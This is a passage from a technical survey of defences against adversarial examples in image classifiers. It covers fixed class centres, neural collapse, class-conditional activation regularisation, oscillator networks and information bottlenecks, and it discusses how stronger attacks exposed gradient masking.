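| Training loss | Clean | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 1% or less | 3.6% |
| Cross-entropy and center loss | 92.8% | 1% or less | 4.3% |
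| Fixed simplex centres, softmax | 92.4% | 1% or less | 9.7% |
| Fixed random centres, squared distance | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| Fixed simplex centres, squared distance | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and training took little extra computation. Under the untargeted attack, random centres account for 14.8 of the 21.2 points gained over cross-entropy, so most of the apparent benefit came from the squared distance rather than the optimal spacing. A deeper ResNet-110 scored 93.6% on clean images and 31.4% under the untargeted attack. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-32 scored 71.9% on clean images, 15.1% under the targeted attack and 21.9% under the untargeted one.

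A successful targeted attack also causes a misclassification, so a good untargeted attack should leave accuracy no higher than a targeted one does. On CIFAR-100, the untargeted attack left accuracy 6.8 points higher, which means it missed adversarial examples. With the budget doubled to 16/255, the same happened on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 17.5% under the untargeted attack and 13.4% under the targeted one.

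Pang and colleagues designed adaptive attacks. Their untargeted PGD pushed the representation away from the centre of its true class, and their targeted PGD pulled it towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. They showed on MNIST, with a two-dimensional latent space, that these attacks moved representations much more efficiently than attacks on cross-entropy.

But pushing a representation away from its own centre is a poor way to cause a mistake. Suppose there are ten classes and C = 10, and an attacker moves a representation from its centre straight outwards to three times its original length. It is now 20 from its own centre but 32.7 from all the others, so the classifier is still right. In their appendix, Pang and colleagues recommend a better objective, the distance to the nearest wrong centre minus the distance to the correct one. They used it only in their Carlini-Wagner attacks,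 not in PGD.

The Carlini-Wagner results were much less encouraging. The average L2 length of a successful untargeted change was 0.07 for the cross-entropy network, 0.17 with Max-Mahalanobis centres and 0.63 for a network with adversarial training. In a change of length 0.17, at most 29 of an image's 3,072 values can move by more than 8/255, so most such changes would nearly fit within the limit at which PGD had left 24.8% accuracy.

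Pang and colleagues also tried SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random queries. Accuracy fell from 57% with 128 samples per estimate to 37% with 8,192. They took this convergence towards the white-box PGD results as evidence against gradient masking. But both attacks used the same objectives, so comparing them could not show whether those objectives were badly chosen. The centres did help against random noise, raising accuracy from 52.0% to 69.3% at a standard deviation of 0.05.

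### How the defence failed

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence to represent the many that replace the usual training loss. They wrote that it came with no adaptive analysis, overlooking the attacks just described. They first looked at the logits, which for this classifier are based on the negative distances to the centres. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200.

The geometry explains these numbers if the logits are squared distances, because 14.9² is about 222. When the representation is at its centre, the softmax gives every wrong class a probability of about e^(−222), or 10^(−96). The smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic is about 10^(−45), so the probability rounds to zero and the gradient vanishes, as in defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant, which breaks distillation, helped the attack only a little here, lowering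 accuracy from 24% to 18%.

Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised

‖g(x′) − μ_i‖²,

the squared distance from the altered image's representation to the centre of a wrong class i. They repeated the attack for every wrong class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the same function that Pang and colleagues had used in their targeted attack, but they had defined it for a single target label. An image that resists being turned into a lorry may still be easy to turn into a deer.

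AutoAttack gave the same verdict on the released ResNet-110, which Croce and Hein tested at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 93.52%, and the four attacks separately left these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 89.48% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 0.00% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00% |

Testing this network only with the white-box cross-entropy attack would have made it look far more robust than any defence on record. The black-box Square Attack beat the cross-entropy attack by more than 50 points, which is one of the standard signs of gradient masking.

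Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, trying several step sizes. Accuracy never fell below 85.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but dropped to between 0.47% and 1.88% with a Carlini-Wagner loss. The network, budget and number of steps were the same, so the loss function alone accounts for the difference of about 84 points.

If an image's representation starts near its centre, a successful attack must move the representation at least 7.45 in latent space, but an attack within the budget can change the image by at most 1.74 in pixel space. For the attack to succeed, the encoder must therefore stretch the change by a factor of at least about 4.3. AutoAttack found a successful change for every image that the network had classified correctly.

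### Fixed centres with adversarial training

Max-Mahalanobis centres could plausibly help in adversarial training. If the network trains on both a clean image and its adversarial version, the loss pulls both representations towards the same centre. The squared distance between the two representations is at most twice the sum of their squared distances to that centre, so lowering the loss limits how far the attack can move the representation, much as the compactness penalty in Angular-AT does.

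Pang and colleagues tested two versions on a ResNet-32, one trained on examples made with targeted PGD and the other on examples made with untargeted PGD. The table gives accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD.

| Adversarial training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Targeted, fixed centres | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
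| Untargeted, fixed centres | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

The 45.1% in the second row is suspiciously high. Doubling the budget lowered this network's accuracy by only 8.4 points, compared with 31.8 for its cross-entropy counterpart, which is another sign of gradient masking.

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy from 55.0% to 43.48% at 8/255. The cross-entropy attack alone left accuracy at 57.07%, so even after adversarial training the fixed centres kept it from finding many adversarial examples. On Mądry's network, the cross-entropy attack left 44.75%, less than a point above the AutoAttack score of 44.04%.

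The adversarially trained network is robust to some extent, and it comes close to Mądry's score with a much smaller architecture. But its clean accuracy is six points lower, and the single-step adversarial training of Wong and colleagues reached almost the same robust accuracy (43.21%) on a ResNet-18. In the untargeted version, the fixed centres' claimed advantage over cross-entropy was only 1.1 points, and AutoAttack then reduced the network's robust accuracy by ten times that amount. Croce and Hein did not test the matching cross-entropy network, so we cannot tell from their result whether the centres helped.

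### Neural collapse and the premise of fixed centres

Long training with cross-entropy tends to end in neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Measured from the overall average, the class averages approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(K−1). This arrangement is the simplex that the Max-Mahalanobis algorithm builds. The last layer's weights also line up with the class averages, and the network ends up picking the class whose average is nearest. Pang and colleagues had assumed instead that cross-entropy leaves the classes scattered.

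Training does not always reach neural collapse, which is much weaker on test images than on training images. Still, cross-entropy can evidently produce dense, well-separated classes, so a lack of density cannot be the main reason ordinary networks are fragile.

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* tested whether neural collapse protects networks against attacks, as some researchers had expected, using a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 rounds. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 destroyed the simplex, while random noise of about the same size hardly disturbed it. The representations of the attacked images jumped from the corner of the correct class to a point in nearly the same direction as the corner of a wrong one, rather than scattering at random. The paper calls this "cluster leaping".

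To study the jumps more closely, they attacked every image of one class so that the network would assign it to the next class in the list. All the attacks succeeded. The averages of the altered images were again evenly spaced in angle and almost lined up with the original corners, although their lengths varied. A wide gap between two corners therefore doesn't prevent an attack if a small change to an image can move its encoding across the gap.

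Adversarial training made the simplices for clean and adversarial training images coincide, though the adversarial images were somewhat more spread out around the corners. TRADES produces robust networks without this arrangement, and its measures of collapse were about ten times worse.

Fixing the class centres at the vertices of a simplex before training mostly gives an arrangement that long training already tends to produce. It does not determine where the encoder maps altered images.

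### Later work on simplex classifiers

Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, proved this using four points in a unit square, two in each class. The horizontal position is 1/4 for points in one class and 3/4 for points in the other. One network maps horizontal position smoothly to a latent coordinate, and its decision boundary lies halfway between the classes, at a distance of 1/4 from every point. A second network gives each point the same latent representation as the first network does, but its encoder has a narrow spike just to the right of each point. Moving a point a small distance η to the right takes it to the tip of the spike, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

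Both networks have perfect clean accuracy, identical logits on the four points and the same class centres, which lie at opposite ends of a line segment, as in the two-class simplex. They cannot be distinguished by any measurement of their clean representations. Yet η can be arbitrarily small, and if it is 0.001, the encoder's Lipschitz constant is at least about 1,960.

Alqithami's experiments are consistent with the proof, although they use learned centres rather than fixed ones. Penalising the spread within classes relative to the spread between them improved clean accuracy on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet when the penalty's strength was controlled automatically. In earlier tests of the approach, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was close to zero. That budget is twice the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, but robust networks should still keep more accuracy than that.

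Fixed simplex classifiers have since been used for other purposes. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) pairs one with an ordinary learned classifier to match the network's confidence more closely to its accuracy. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) uses one on datasets where some classes have few images, and gives the rarer classes a larger margin during training.

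*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) returns to robustness and deals with the same kind of unbalanced data. Frequent classes can crowd out rare ones during adversarial training, so the method adds a penalty that draws the class weight vectors W towards a simplex:

‖WᵀW − αI − β11ᵀ‖².

Here I is the identity matrix, 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones, and α and β are constants. The penalty is zero when all the weight vectors have the same length and all pairs form the same angle. The paper argues that increasing the smallest angle between weight vectors directly increases the certifiable margin. For changes to the image, this can hold only if the encoder's Lipschitz constant stays bounded. In Alqithami's example, the two weight vectors are 180° apart, the largest angle possible, but the nearest adversarial example can be arbitrarily close.

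## Class-conditional activation regularisation, which reserves coordinates for each class

Class-conditional activation regularisation (CCAR), which Samanta and colleagues proposed in April 2026, assigns each class a block of latent coordinates rather than the single point used in the Max-Mahalanobis approach. Images of a class can differ freely within that block, but the training loss penalises activity outside it. Samanta and colleagues present CCAR as an efficient alternative to adversarial training, one that needs no attacks during training.

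### The mask and the penalty

Before training, the designer divides the D latent coordinates among the C classes. Each class gets K consecutive coordinates, where K is D/C rounded down. In a ResNet-18, the layer before the head has 512 coordinates, so with 100 classes each class gets five. Class 1 has coordinates 1 to 5, class 2 has 6 to 10, and class 100 has 496 to 500. The last 12 coordinates belong to no class, and the penalty suppresses them for every image.

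The mask M(y) for class y is a list of 512 ones and zeros. It has a zero at each of the class's own five coordinates and a one at the other 507. For an image of class y with latent representation z, the penalty is

‖M(y) ⊙ z‖² / (D − K),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate. This is the average squared value of the forbidden coordinates. Each training update works as follows:

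1. Run a batch of images through the encoder and the head, and compute the cross-entropy loss.
2. For each image, look up the mask for its label and compute the penalty.
3. Average the penalties over the batch, multiply by a constant λ and add the result to the cross-entropy.
4. Adjust the encoder and the head to reduce the total.

Samanta and colleagues chose λ = 3. The penalty adds almost no computation, and the mask is not used after training because it depends on the label the network must predict.

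The penalty averages over 507 coordinates, so a single large activation in a forbidden coordinate adds little to the loss. A value of 5, for example, adds only 3 × 25/507 ≈ 0.15, about as much as the cross-entropy of an image whose correct class gets a probability of 86%.

The encoder follows the allocation only loosely. Following it exactly would make at least 99% of the coordinates zero for every image. The measured share was about 58% on CIFAR-100, compared with 11% for ordinary training. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it was about 28%, compared with under 2%. A squared penalty pushes more weakly as a value approaches zero, so it leaves many small values. The classes still became much better separated. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of between-class to within-class spread rose from 0.77 to 2.44.

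### The stability bound

Samanta and colleagues derive their bound for an ideal network. The representation z of a class-y image is zero outside y's block, and the head's weight vector w_k for each class k is zero outside k's block. The correct class then has the score w_y·z, and every other class scores zero. Suppose something shifts the representation by δ:

1. Class k overtakes y only if w_k·(z + δ) is greater than w_y·(z + δ).
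2. Because w_k·z is zero, this requires (w_k − w_y)·δ to be greater than w_y·z.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w_k − w_y)·δ is at most ‖w_k − w_y‖ times ‖δ‖.

The answer therefore cannot change as long as, for every wrong class k,

‖δ‖ < w_y·z / ‖w_y − w_k‖.

For example, take two classes with two coordinates each, and let z = (3, 4, 0, 0), w_y = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and w_k = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The correct class y scores 5, class k scores 0, and the weight vectors are √2 apart, so no shift of z shorter than 5/√2 ≈ 3.54 can change the predicted class. The shift (−1.5, −2, 1.5, 2) has exactly this length and gives both classes a score of 2.5.

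Samanta and colleagues conclude that an attacker must put a lot of activity into the wrong class's block. In the example, only half of the attacker's effort goes there, while the other half weakens the correct class in its own block.

The assumption that a class's weights vanish outside its own block is also doubtful, because cross-entropy pushes class y's weights on class k's block below zero whenever the network gives y some probability on an image of class k. Samanta and colleagues argue that cross-entropy gives no reason to keep these weights, so weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, removes them.

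The bound still holds if the difference between the two scores replaces w_y·z. The bound is then the distance from z to the plane where the two scores are equal, which is valid for any linear head, with or without reserved blocks. CCAR might still increase that distance. Its blocks put the classes at right angles, so two class centres of length 10 are 14.1 apart, almost the same as the 14.2 that a simplex gives for 100 classes.

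The bound covers only shifts in latent space, and the CCAR penalty doesn't limit how much the encoder amplifies a change to the image. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an 8/255 attack can change the image by an L2 distance of up to 1.74. The encoder would need to amplify that change by a factor of only about two to exceed the margin of 3.54 in the example.

### Random noise and chosen directions

A second argument is that when random noise is spread evenly over a latent representation of 512 coordinates, only about 1% of its energy (its squared length) goes into the five coordinates of any one class. Samanta and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of classes, the chance of a much larger share falls exponentially as the number of coordinates, D, grows.

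With only five coordinates per class, this guarantee is weak for moderate amounts of noise. Under the paper's formula, the chance that a given block receives at least twice its average energy is at most 46%. For ten times the average, it is below one in ten million.

The argument does not cover an attacker, who chooses the direction of the shift. As with changes to pixels, a random shift has to be much longer than an aimed one to have the same effect, typically √512 ≈ 23 times as long in 512 dimensions. The proof also applies only to noise added after the encoder. Noise in the pixels passes through the encoder first and may not come out evenly spread.

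### Results with wrong labels

Most of the published evidence for CCAR concerns wrong training labels rather than altered images. Samanta and colleagues randomly replaced some of the labels, froze the trained ResNet-18 encoder and fitted a new linear classifier to its output. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The contrastive method adds a loss that pulls together the representations of two altered copies of the same image.

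| Dataset and wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Center loss | Contrastive | CCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 0% | 74.46% | 75.39% | 75.65% | 75.69% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 70.97% | 74.15% | 74.94% | 75.25% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 52.74% | 69.70% | 72.34% | 74.21% |
| ImageNet-100, 0% | 77.64% | 78.34% | 79.84% | 80.62% |
| ImageNet-100, 40% | 76.20% | 76.86% | 79.34% | 80.52% |
| ImageNet-100, 90% | 69.08% | 74.08% | 79.50% | 79.98% |

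When 90% of the labels in CIFAR-100 are wrong, CCAR beats cross-entropy by 21.5 points but the contrastive method by only 1.9. On ImageNet-100, it beats the contrastive method by half a point.

Two appendices describe the set-up differently. In one, the share of wrong labels varies while the linear classifier trains on a frozen encoder. The other refers to whole models trained with 40% wrong labels. If the encoder had learned from correct labels, it would already separate the classes, and the small losses with 90% wrong labels would be less surprising. If it had learned from the wrong labels, the mask would have pushed most images towards the wrong block.

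Samanta and colleagues also used label noise to choose the form of the penalty. With 90% wrong labels on CIFAR-100, penalising absolute values instead of squares gave 69.14%, and three other variants gave between 72.75% and 73.29%. They did not compare the variants under attack.

### Results with altered images

Samanta and colleagues tested CCAR on altered images from ImageNet-100 and compared it only with plain cross-entropy. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, ran FGSM at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and ran 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. CCAR was consistently more accurate than the baseline under Gaussian noise and FGSM, but about as accurate under PGD.

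Their explanation is that the geometry helps against random changes and single-step attacks, but does not alter the local curvature enough to resist an iterative attack. This fits the difference between the two attacks, since only PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

Even the gains under noise and FGSM may partly reflect CCAR's higher accuracy on unaltered images. The networks in these tests had trained with 40% wrong labels, and in that setting CCAR's lead on unaltered ImageNet-100 images was 4.3 points.

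The paper recommends CCAR as an alternative to adversarial training, but its experiments include no adversarially trained network, either as a baseline or combined with CCAR. Ordinary networks usually fall to about 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training had 21.26% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the stronger AutoAttack. Samanta and colleagues also did not attack the networks trained with center loss and the contrastive loss.

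Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found nearly the opposite pattern in an older experiment, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. They trained networks with a loss term that raised or lowered each unit's class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly the unit responds to the class that activates it most than to the others. Lower selectivity improved a ResNet-18's accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar damage from 13.5% to 17%. Higher selectivity did not improve accuracy on those images, but it made networks more robust to FGSM and PGD.

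Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in every layer except the last, whereas CCAR acts on one layer. More selective networks also had smaller gradients from input to output, so their robustness may have come from a lower L. But the PGD attack took steps of only 0.0001, so it needed more than 600 steps to reach the edge of its 16/255 budget. If it ran for fewer, it tested a smaller budget than 16/255.

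### Geometry-aware training, one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, apply a geometric loss to every hidden layer. They train the first layer, freeze it, train the second on its output, and so on. Each layer's loss is

| d_F / d_B − α | + β · cross-entropy.

Here d_F measures the squared distances in that layer between images of different classes, and d_B between images of the same class. The cross-entropy comes from a temporary head with fixed random weights. The target ratio α is only slightly above 1, for example 1.1, so the method requires far less separation than a simplex or CCAR. Ren and colleagues wanted to keep some variety within each class.

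Ren and colleagues tested a fully connected network with three hidden layers on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of 28 by 28 pixels. As FGSM or Gaussian noise grew stronger, its accuracy fell more slowly than that of a similar network with ordinary training, especially when they classified from the deeper layers. They attribute this to a smoother representation, in which a few directions account for most of the variation.

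CCAR beat its baseline in these same two kinds of test. The main experiments include no iterated attack, so they cannot rule out the same failure under PGD. Ren and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of adversarial training, but they mainly compare CCAR with ordinary training.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

The coupled-oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues has much stronger evidence. Their method, oscillatory predictive learning, constrains the latent representation without assigning any part of it to a class. Each oscillator is a vector of N numbers with length 1. When N = 2, it is a point on the unit circle, described completely by its angle.

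The encoder has 64 such oscillators at every position in the image. At each step, the image and the neighbouring oscillators pull on each oscillator, which also has its own learned rotation, and the network then rescales it to length 1. After three steps, the network computes features that depend only on the angles between oscillators and passes them to the next of three such blocks. Neighbours are meant to pull a disturbed oscillator back into alignment before the disturbance grows.

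*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) introduced this encoder and reported robust accuracies of 58.91% and 51.56% on CIFAR-10 for two versions trained only on clean images. Habibi and colleagues added an initial training stage in which the encoder learns to predict the representation of one altered copy of an image from another. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The white-box column uses AutoAttack's version for randomised models, and the last column uses adversarial examples made with 100 steps of PGD on a separate ResNet-50.

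| Network | Clean | White-box | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% | – |
| ResNet-50 with predictive training | 82.04% | 0.17% | – |
| Oscillators, N = 2 | 84.99% | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| Oscillators, N = 2, with predictive training | 86.81% | 76.63% | 70.59% |
| Oscillators, N = 4, with predictive training | 92.06% | 0.03% | – |

The transferred examples fooled the full method more often than the white-box attack did, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. They show that the method's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, below the RobustBench leader's 75.28%. Predictive training added 11.65 points under the white-box attack but only 3.54 under the transferred attack, so much of its apparent benefit may come from making adversarial examples harder for the white-box attack to find.

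The white-box test was also narrower than standard AutoAttack. It used the version for randomised models, which has two untargeted attacks and omits the targeted ones that caused most of the accuracy loss for Max-Mahalanobis centres. Habibi and colleagues also trained a model without random starting states, which scored 76.81%. Standard AutoAttack could test that model directly.

Fixing every oscillator's length at 1 prevents the network from inflating its latent space, but does not limit how quickly an oscillator turns when the image changes. The networks with N = 4 also fix the length at 1, yet have almost no robustness. Habibi and colleagues suspect that an oscillator made of two numbers has too little freedom to follow the attacker's gradient independently of its neighbours, while one made of four has enough. They have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust. In their list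 of trial runs, two runs with identical settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, although five runs of the main version varied by less than a percentage point.

Training took about 1/358 of the computation used for an adversarially trained model that scores 73.71% under standard AutoAttack. This would be a considerable saving if a large part of the robustness remains under an attack designed for the oscillators.

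### When accuracy and stable representations disagree

CCAR and geometry-aware training adjust the distances between clean images. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) instead measured how far an attack moves a representation. They trained 48 small, fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had ordinary training, and 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets.

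All three attacks follow the gradient but scale it differently. FGSM moves every pixel by ε. The L2 attack scales the gradient to a length of ε, and the L-infinity attack scales it so that its largest entry is ε. The main measure, displacement, is the average distance an attack moves a representation, divided by the typical distance between the representations of two clean images. The division removes the effect of the latent space's overall scale.

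The table gives accuracy at the second-highest budget, where ε is 16/255 for FGSM and the L-infinity attack and 1.0 for the L2 attack.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy under the same attack | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.6% |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| L2 | 69.6% | 68.4% |
| L-infinity | 82.1% | 53.1% |

When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the L-infinity networks looked the most robust because they were the most accurate. But their representations moved the furthest on average across all three attacks, by 15% of the typical distance between clean images. The FGSM networks' representations moved the least, and ranking the defences by stability reversed their ranking by accuracy.

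The contradiction arose because the attacks differed in strength. At the same ε, the L-infinity attack's changes had an average L2 length of 0.32, compared with 1.33 for FGSM, because only the pixel with the largest gradient changed by the full ε. The L-infinity attack lowered the undefended networks' accuracy by 12.7 points, while FGSM lowered it by 59.7. When every network faced FGSM, the ranking by accuracy matched the ranking by stability. Ismalej and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and stability, but an equally strong attack on every network would have removed this disagreement.

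Displacement cannot replace accuracy because it does not show whether a representation crossed a decision boundary. At the highest budget, FGSM moved the undefended networks' representations by 0.414 of the typical distance and reduced their accuracy to 3.8%. For the L-infinity networks, displacement was more than a quarter lower, at 0.300, but accuracy was only 19.2%. The FGSM networks had a displacement of 0.206 and an accuracy of 53.3%. These figures come from single-step attacks, and an iterated attack could move the representations further.

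## Information bottlenecks and discrete latent codes

A latent representation made of several hundred unrestricted numbers can easily hold whatever an attacker adds to an image. Some defences limit how much information the representation can hold, and aim to remove small perturbations while keeping the evidence about the class. Information bottlenecks add noise to the representation and penalise the encoder for the information that remains despite the noise. Discrete latent codes replace the representation with entries from a finite list. Both also make gradients harder for an attacker to use, so early tests greatly overstated their robustness.

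### The variational information bottleneck

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a good representation Z of an input X should reveal a lot about the label Y and little else about X, which means maximising

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X).

Neither term is practical to compute for a deep network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that ordinary training can optimise. Their encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate, then draws the coordinate at random from that bell curve. The loss, often called VIB, is

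cross-entropy of the head on the noisy code + β · KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) ).

The second term measures how far the encoder's bell curve is from a standard one that is the same for every image. For a single coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1) − ln σ. When μ = 0 and σ = 1, the term is zero and the coordinate is pure noise, carrying no information about the image. When μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the term is 3.8 nats, or about 5.5 bits, and each further halving of σ adds roughly one bit.

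The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises information in the code. At β = 0 the encoder shrinks σ towards zero and the network becomes almost deterministic. If β is too large, the code carries less than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues put a bottleneck on top of a pretrained network's features. With β = 0.01 the code carried about 45 bits per image and the classifier reached 80.12% accuracy, while with β = 0 it carried over 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%.

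They expected robustness because each image maps to a cloud of codes instead of a point. If σ is 0.1, a perturbation that moves μ from 2 to 2.05 is mostly lost in the noise. But the training loss doesn't stop the encoder from moving μ much further on an altered image. The bottleneck has to preserve the class, which is all an attacker needs to change. If two classes sit at μ = 2 and μ = −2, an adversarial image that lands at −2 uses exactly as many bits as a genuine image of that class.

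### The original robustness results

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues attacked fully connected networks with FGSM and with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under Carlini-Wagner, an ordinary network and one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, both fell to 0% accuracy. VIB networks kept much higher accuracy over a broad range of β. A surprising amount of this robustness remained even as β approached zero, so compression cannot explain all of it.

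Deep Variational Information Bottleneck reports an attack that altered 30 correctly classified ImageNet images to make networks label them as soccer balls. It always succeeded against the two networks without a bottleneck, but only 17 times against the network with a variational information bottleneck (VIB). The VIB network misclassified the other 13 altered images too, but as other classes. The average perturbation was also larger for VIB, with an L2 norm of 43.3, compared with 6.5 for a deterministic network on the same features.

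As with Defense-GAN, the failures of an attack that has no perturbation budget suggest that its search got stuck.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, attributed adversarial examples and several other failures to networks retaining too much information about their training data. His version of the bottleneck, CEB, compares each code with a bell curve for its own class instead of one curve for all images, so it penalises the encoder only for information beyond what identifies the class.

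In the implementation that Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, tested, every coordinate has noise of standard deviation 1, and the average penalty simplifies to

e^(−ρ) · ½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖²,

where f(x) is the encoder's output before the noise and μ_y is a learned centre for the correct class. Apart from the weight, this is the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss with movable centres. A lower ρ means a tighter bottleneck: the weight is 0.05 at ρ = 3 and 0.37 at ρ = 1. The noise is present only during training.

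Fischer and Alemi trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. The networks' clean accuracy ranged from 93.9% to 95.1%, compared with 87.3% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. Many of the CEB networks were also more accurate than Mądry's under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the attack used to train Mądry's network. Lower values of ρ generally gave higher robust accuracy. On ImageNet, CEB raised a ResNet-152's accuracy under a targeted PGD attack from 0.09% to about 17%.

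Some details of the CIFAR-10 tests now look suspicious. PGD's steps were so short that 20 of them could change a pixel value by at most 10.7/255, which left the attack little room to recover from a bad starting point. The results also depended on removing batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations. CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the same attack.

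Under an L2 version of PGD, an ordinary network scored 66%, while Mądry's adversarially trained network scored only 45.7%. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new norm. The attack may instead have worked properly on Mądry's network and badly on Fischer and Alemi's.

### The re-evaluation

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) tested both methods for gradient masking. The team included Alemi, who had worked on both original evaluations.

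On MNIST they reproduced large gains for VIB under FGSM. But accuracy stayed above the chance level of 10% even at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey. When they ran 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.2, accuracy fell to zero as the number of random starting points grew. At a budget of 0.1, VIB was less robust than the ordinary network when the attack used enough restarts.

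Restarts matter because an image counts as robust only if every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, 80% of images survive one attempt but only about 1% survive twenty. On a network with a smooth loss, the attempts end in similar places and extra attempts add little, as Mądry and colleagues found with 100,000 starting points.

On CIFAR-10, the team trained a ResNet-18 with ten random seeds per setting. Under Mądry's 20-step PGD attack with a single start, some of the undefended networks scored higher than the 45.8% of his adversarially trained network. Evidently, a network without a bottleneck can match the published CEB results if the attack is weak enough.

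For a stronger test, they combined three attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and five restarts
- APGD on the logit-ratio loss from AutoAttack, also with 100 steps and five restarts
- MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and ten restarts

The undefended networks fell to 0% accuracy. CEB networks varied widely from seed to seed, and the best kept 15.8% at 8/255, compared with 44.28% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. The combination of attacks used on the CEB networks included no gradient-free attack, which might have lowered their accuracy further. The best network's cross-entropy loss was almost flat in places around a test image, which explains why attacks on that loss made little progress.

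Gradient masking therefore accounts for all of VIB's apparent robustness on MNIST at a budget of 0.2, and for most of CEB's on CIFAR-10. Korshunova and colleagues left open whether the remaining 15.8% is real. They could not explain the variation between seeds, and some of it may come from attacks that still failed.

They also built a toy problem in which compression should favour robust features. The sign of one feature, which ranges from −10 to 10, always matches the label. The sign of a second, which ranges from −1 to 1, matches it 90% of the time. One bit from the first feature is enough to determine the label, but a VIB classifier also used the second, so shifting the second feature by 1 could fool it. They suggest that approximations in the loss or the training procedure may be responsible.

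*IB-RAR* (2023) combines information bottlenecks with adversarial training by adding mutual-information penalties on several layers, and reports that these penalties make adversarially trained networks more robust.

### What rounding does to a small shift

Discrete codes limit capacity without adding random noise. In the simplest case, the encoder outputs one number z, and the system rounds it to the nearest whole number before passing it to the head. Each whole number then has a cell one unit wide, with boundaries at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on.

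Suppose an attacker can raise z by 0.1. An image at z = 2.1 moves to 2.2, and both values round to 2, so rounding removes the perturbation. But an image at z = 2.45 moves to 2.55, and rounding changes its code from 2 to 3, a shift ten times as large as the attacker's.

If z is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, a shift of 0.1 crosses a boundary one time in ten, and the rounded value then moves by 1. The average movement is still 0.1. With many coordinates, rounding can even increase the L2 length of the change. For example, shifting 64 coordinates by 0.1 each gives a change of length 0.8 before rounding and about 2.5 afterwards, because about six coordinates move by 1.

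The rounding step has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two points on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close but still round to different values. A guarantee therefore has to come from the encoder, through the m/L rule, where the margin m is the distance from z to the nearest cell boundary. When rounding to the nearest integer, that distance is 0.4 at z = 2.1 and 0.05 at z = 2.45.

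### Why rounding blocks gradients

Within a cell, a small change in z does not change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero. At a boundary, the rounded value jumps and has no derivative. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive layers, so the gradient with respect to the image is also zero, and PGD cannot use it to find the adversarial example at 2.55, even though that example still exists.

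Designers face the same obstacle when they train the encoder. They usually use the straight-through estimator, which rounds as normal on the forward pass and copies the gradient unchanged through the rounding step on the backward pass. An attacker can use the same trick, which is BPDA with the identity function as the approximation.

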